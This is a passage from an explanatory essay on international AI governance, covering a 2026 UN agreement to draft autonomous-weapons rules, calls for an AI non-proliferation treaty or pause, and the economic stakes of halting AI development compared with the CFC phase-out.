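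An incident channel mostly solves a coordination problem, since neither government wants the other to mistake an accident for an attack. It doesn't restrict what either government can do, but it could help with the assurance problem if regular contact gave each better grounds for judging what the other believes about the danger.

Governments are moving towards rules for one military use of AI. On 21 November 2026, after 13 years of discussion, governments at a UN arms conference in Geneva agreed to start developing international rules for autonomous weapons. The Science Diplomat reported that experts have two years to draft the text and that governments have not decided whether it will be binding. The United States had proposed five years of work towards a non-binding agreement, and Russia has also resisted binding rules. Even a binding text would cover weapons and would not restrict the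 development of more powerful AI models.

Calls for stronger measures have become more prominent. *The Perils of Pausing AI*, a Washington Free Beacon opinion piece that opposes such calls, describes several. The writer Sebastian Mallaby called in *Foreign Affairs* for an AI equivalent of the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Thousands of AI company employees asked the US government to support international work on tools for pacing automated AI development. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez are promoting a bill to ban building more AI computing capacity in the United States, along with related exports.

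The Washington Free Beacon replies that four more countries have acquired nuclear weapons since the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and that American protection did more than the treaty to stop allies from building them. The point about American protection is plausible and agrees with Emery-Xu and colleagues on why smaller states accept limits. Citing four new nuclear states against the treaty holds it to a very high standard, since dozens of countries could have built the bomb and did not. The article's point that attackers already use downloadable models for hacking is a stronger objection, because a treaty cannot recall those models.

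### The money at stake

Much more money depends on AI than depended on CFCs. Cutting CFCs was estimated to cost the United States $21 billion, or roughly $60 billion in today's money. Epoch AI puts AI investment at 1.4% of US GDP, which comes to about $430 billion a year. At that rate, American investors spend the estimated cost of the CFC cuts in less than two months.

A halt lasting decades would wipe out much of the value of those data centres, because investors paid for many of them expecting better models. The losses would be smaller than the total investment, since companies could keep selling access to existing models. The losses would fall heavily on the United States, which would have to propose or at least accept the treaty.

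AI companies are also in a different position from DuPont. CFCs brought in only about 2% of DuPont's revenue, and DuPont could sell the replacements. OpenAI and Anthropic earn nearly all their revenue from AI, and a cap would leave them with no substitute to sell for the better general models it stopped them from building.
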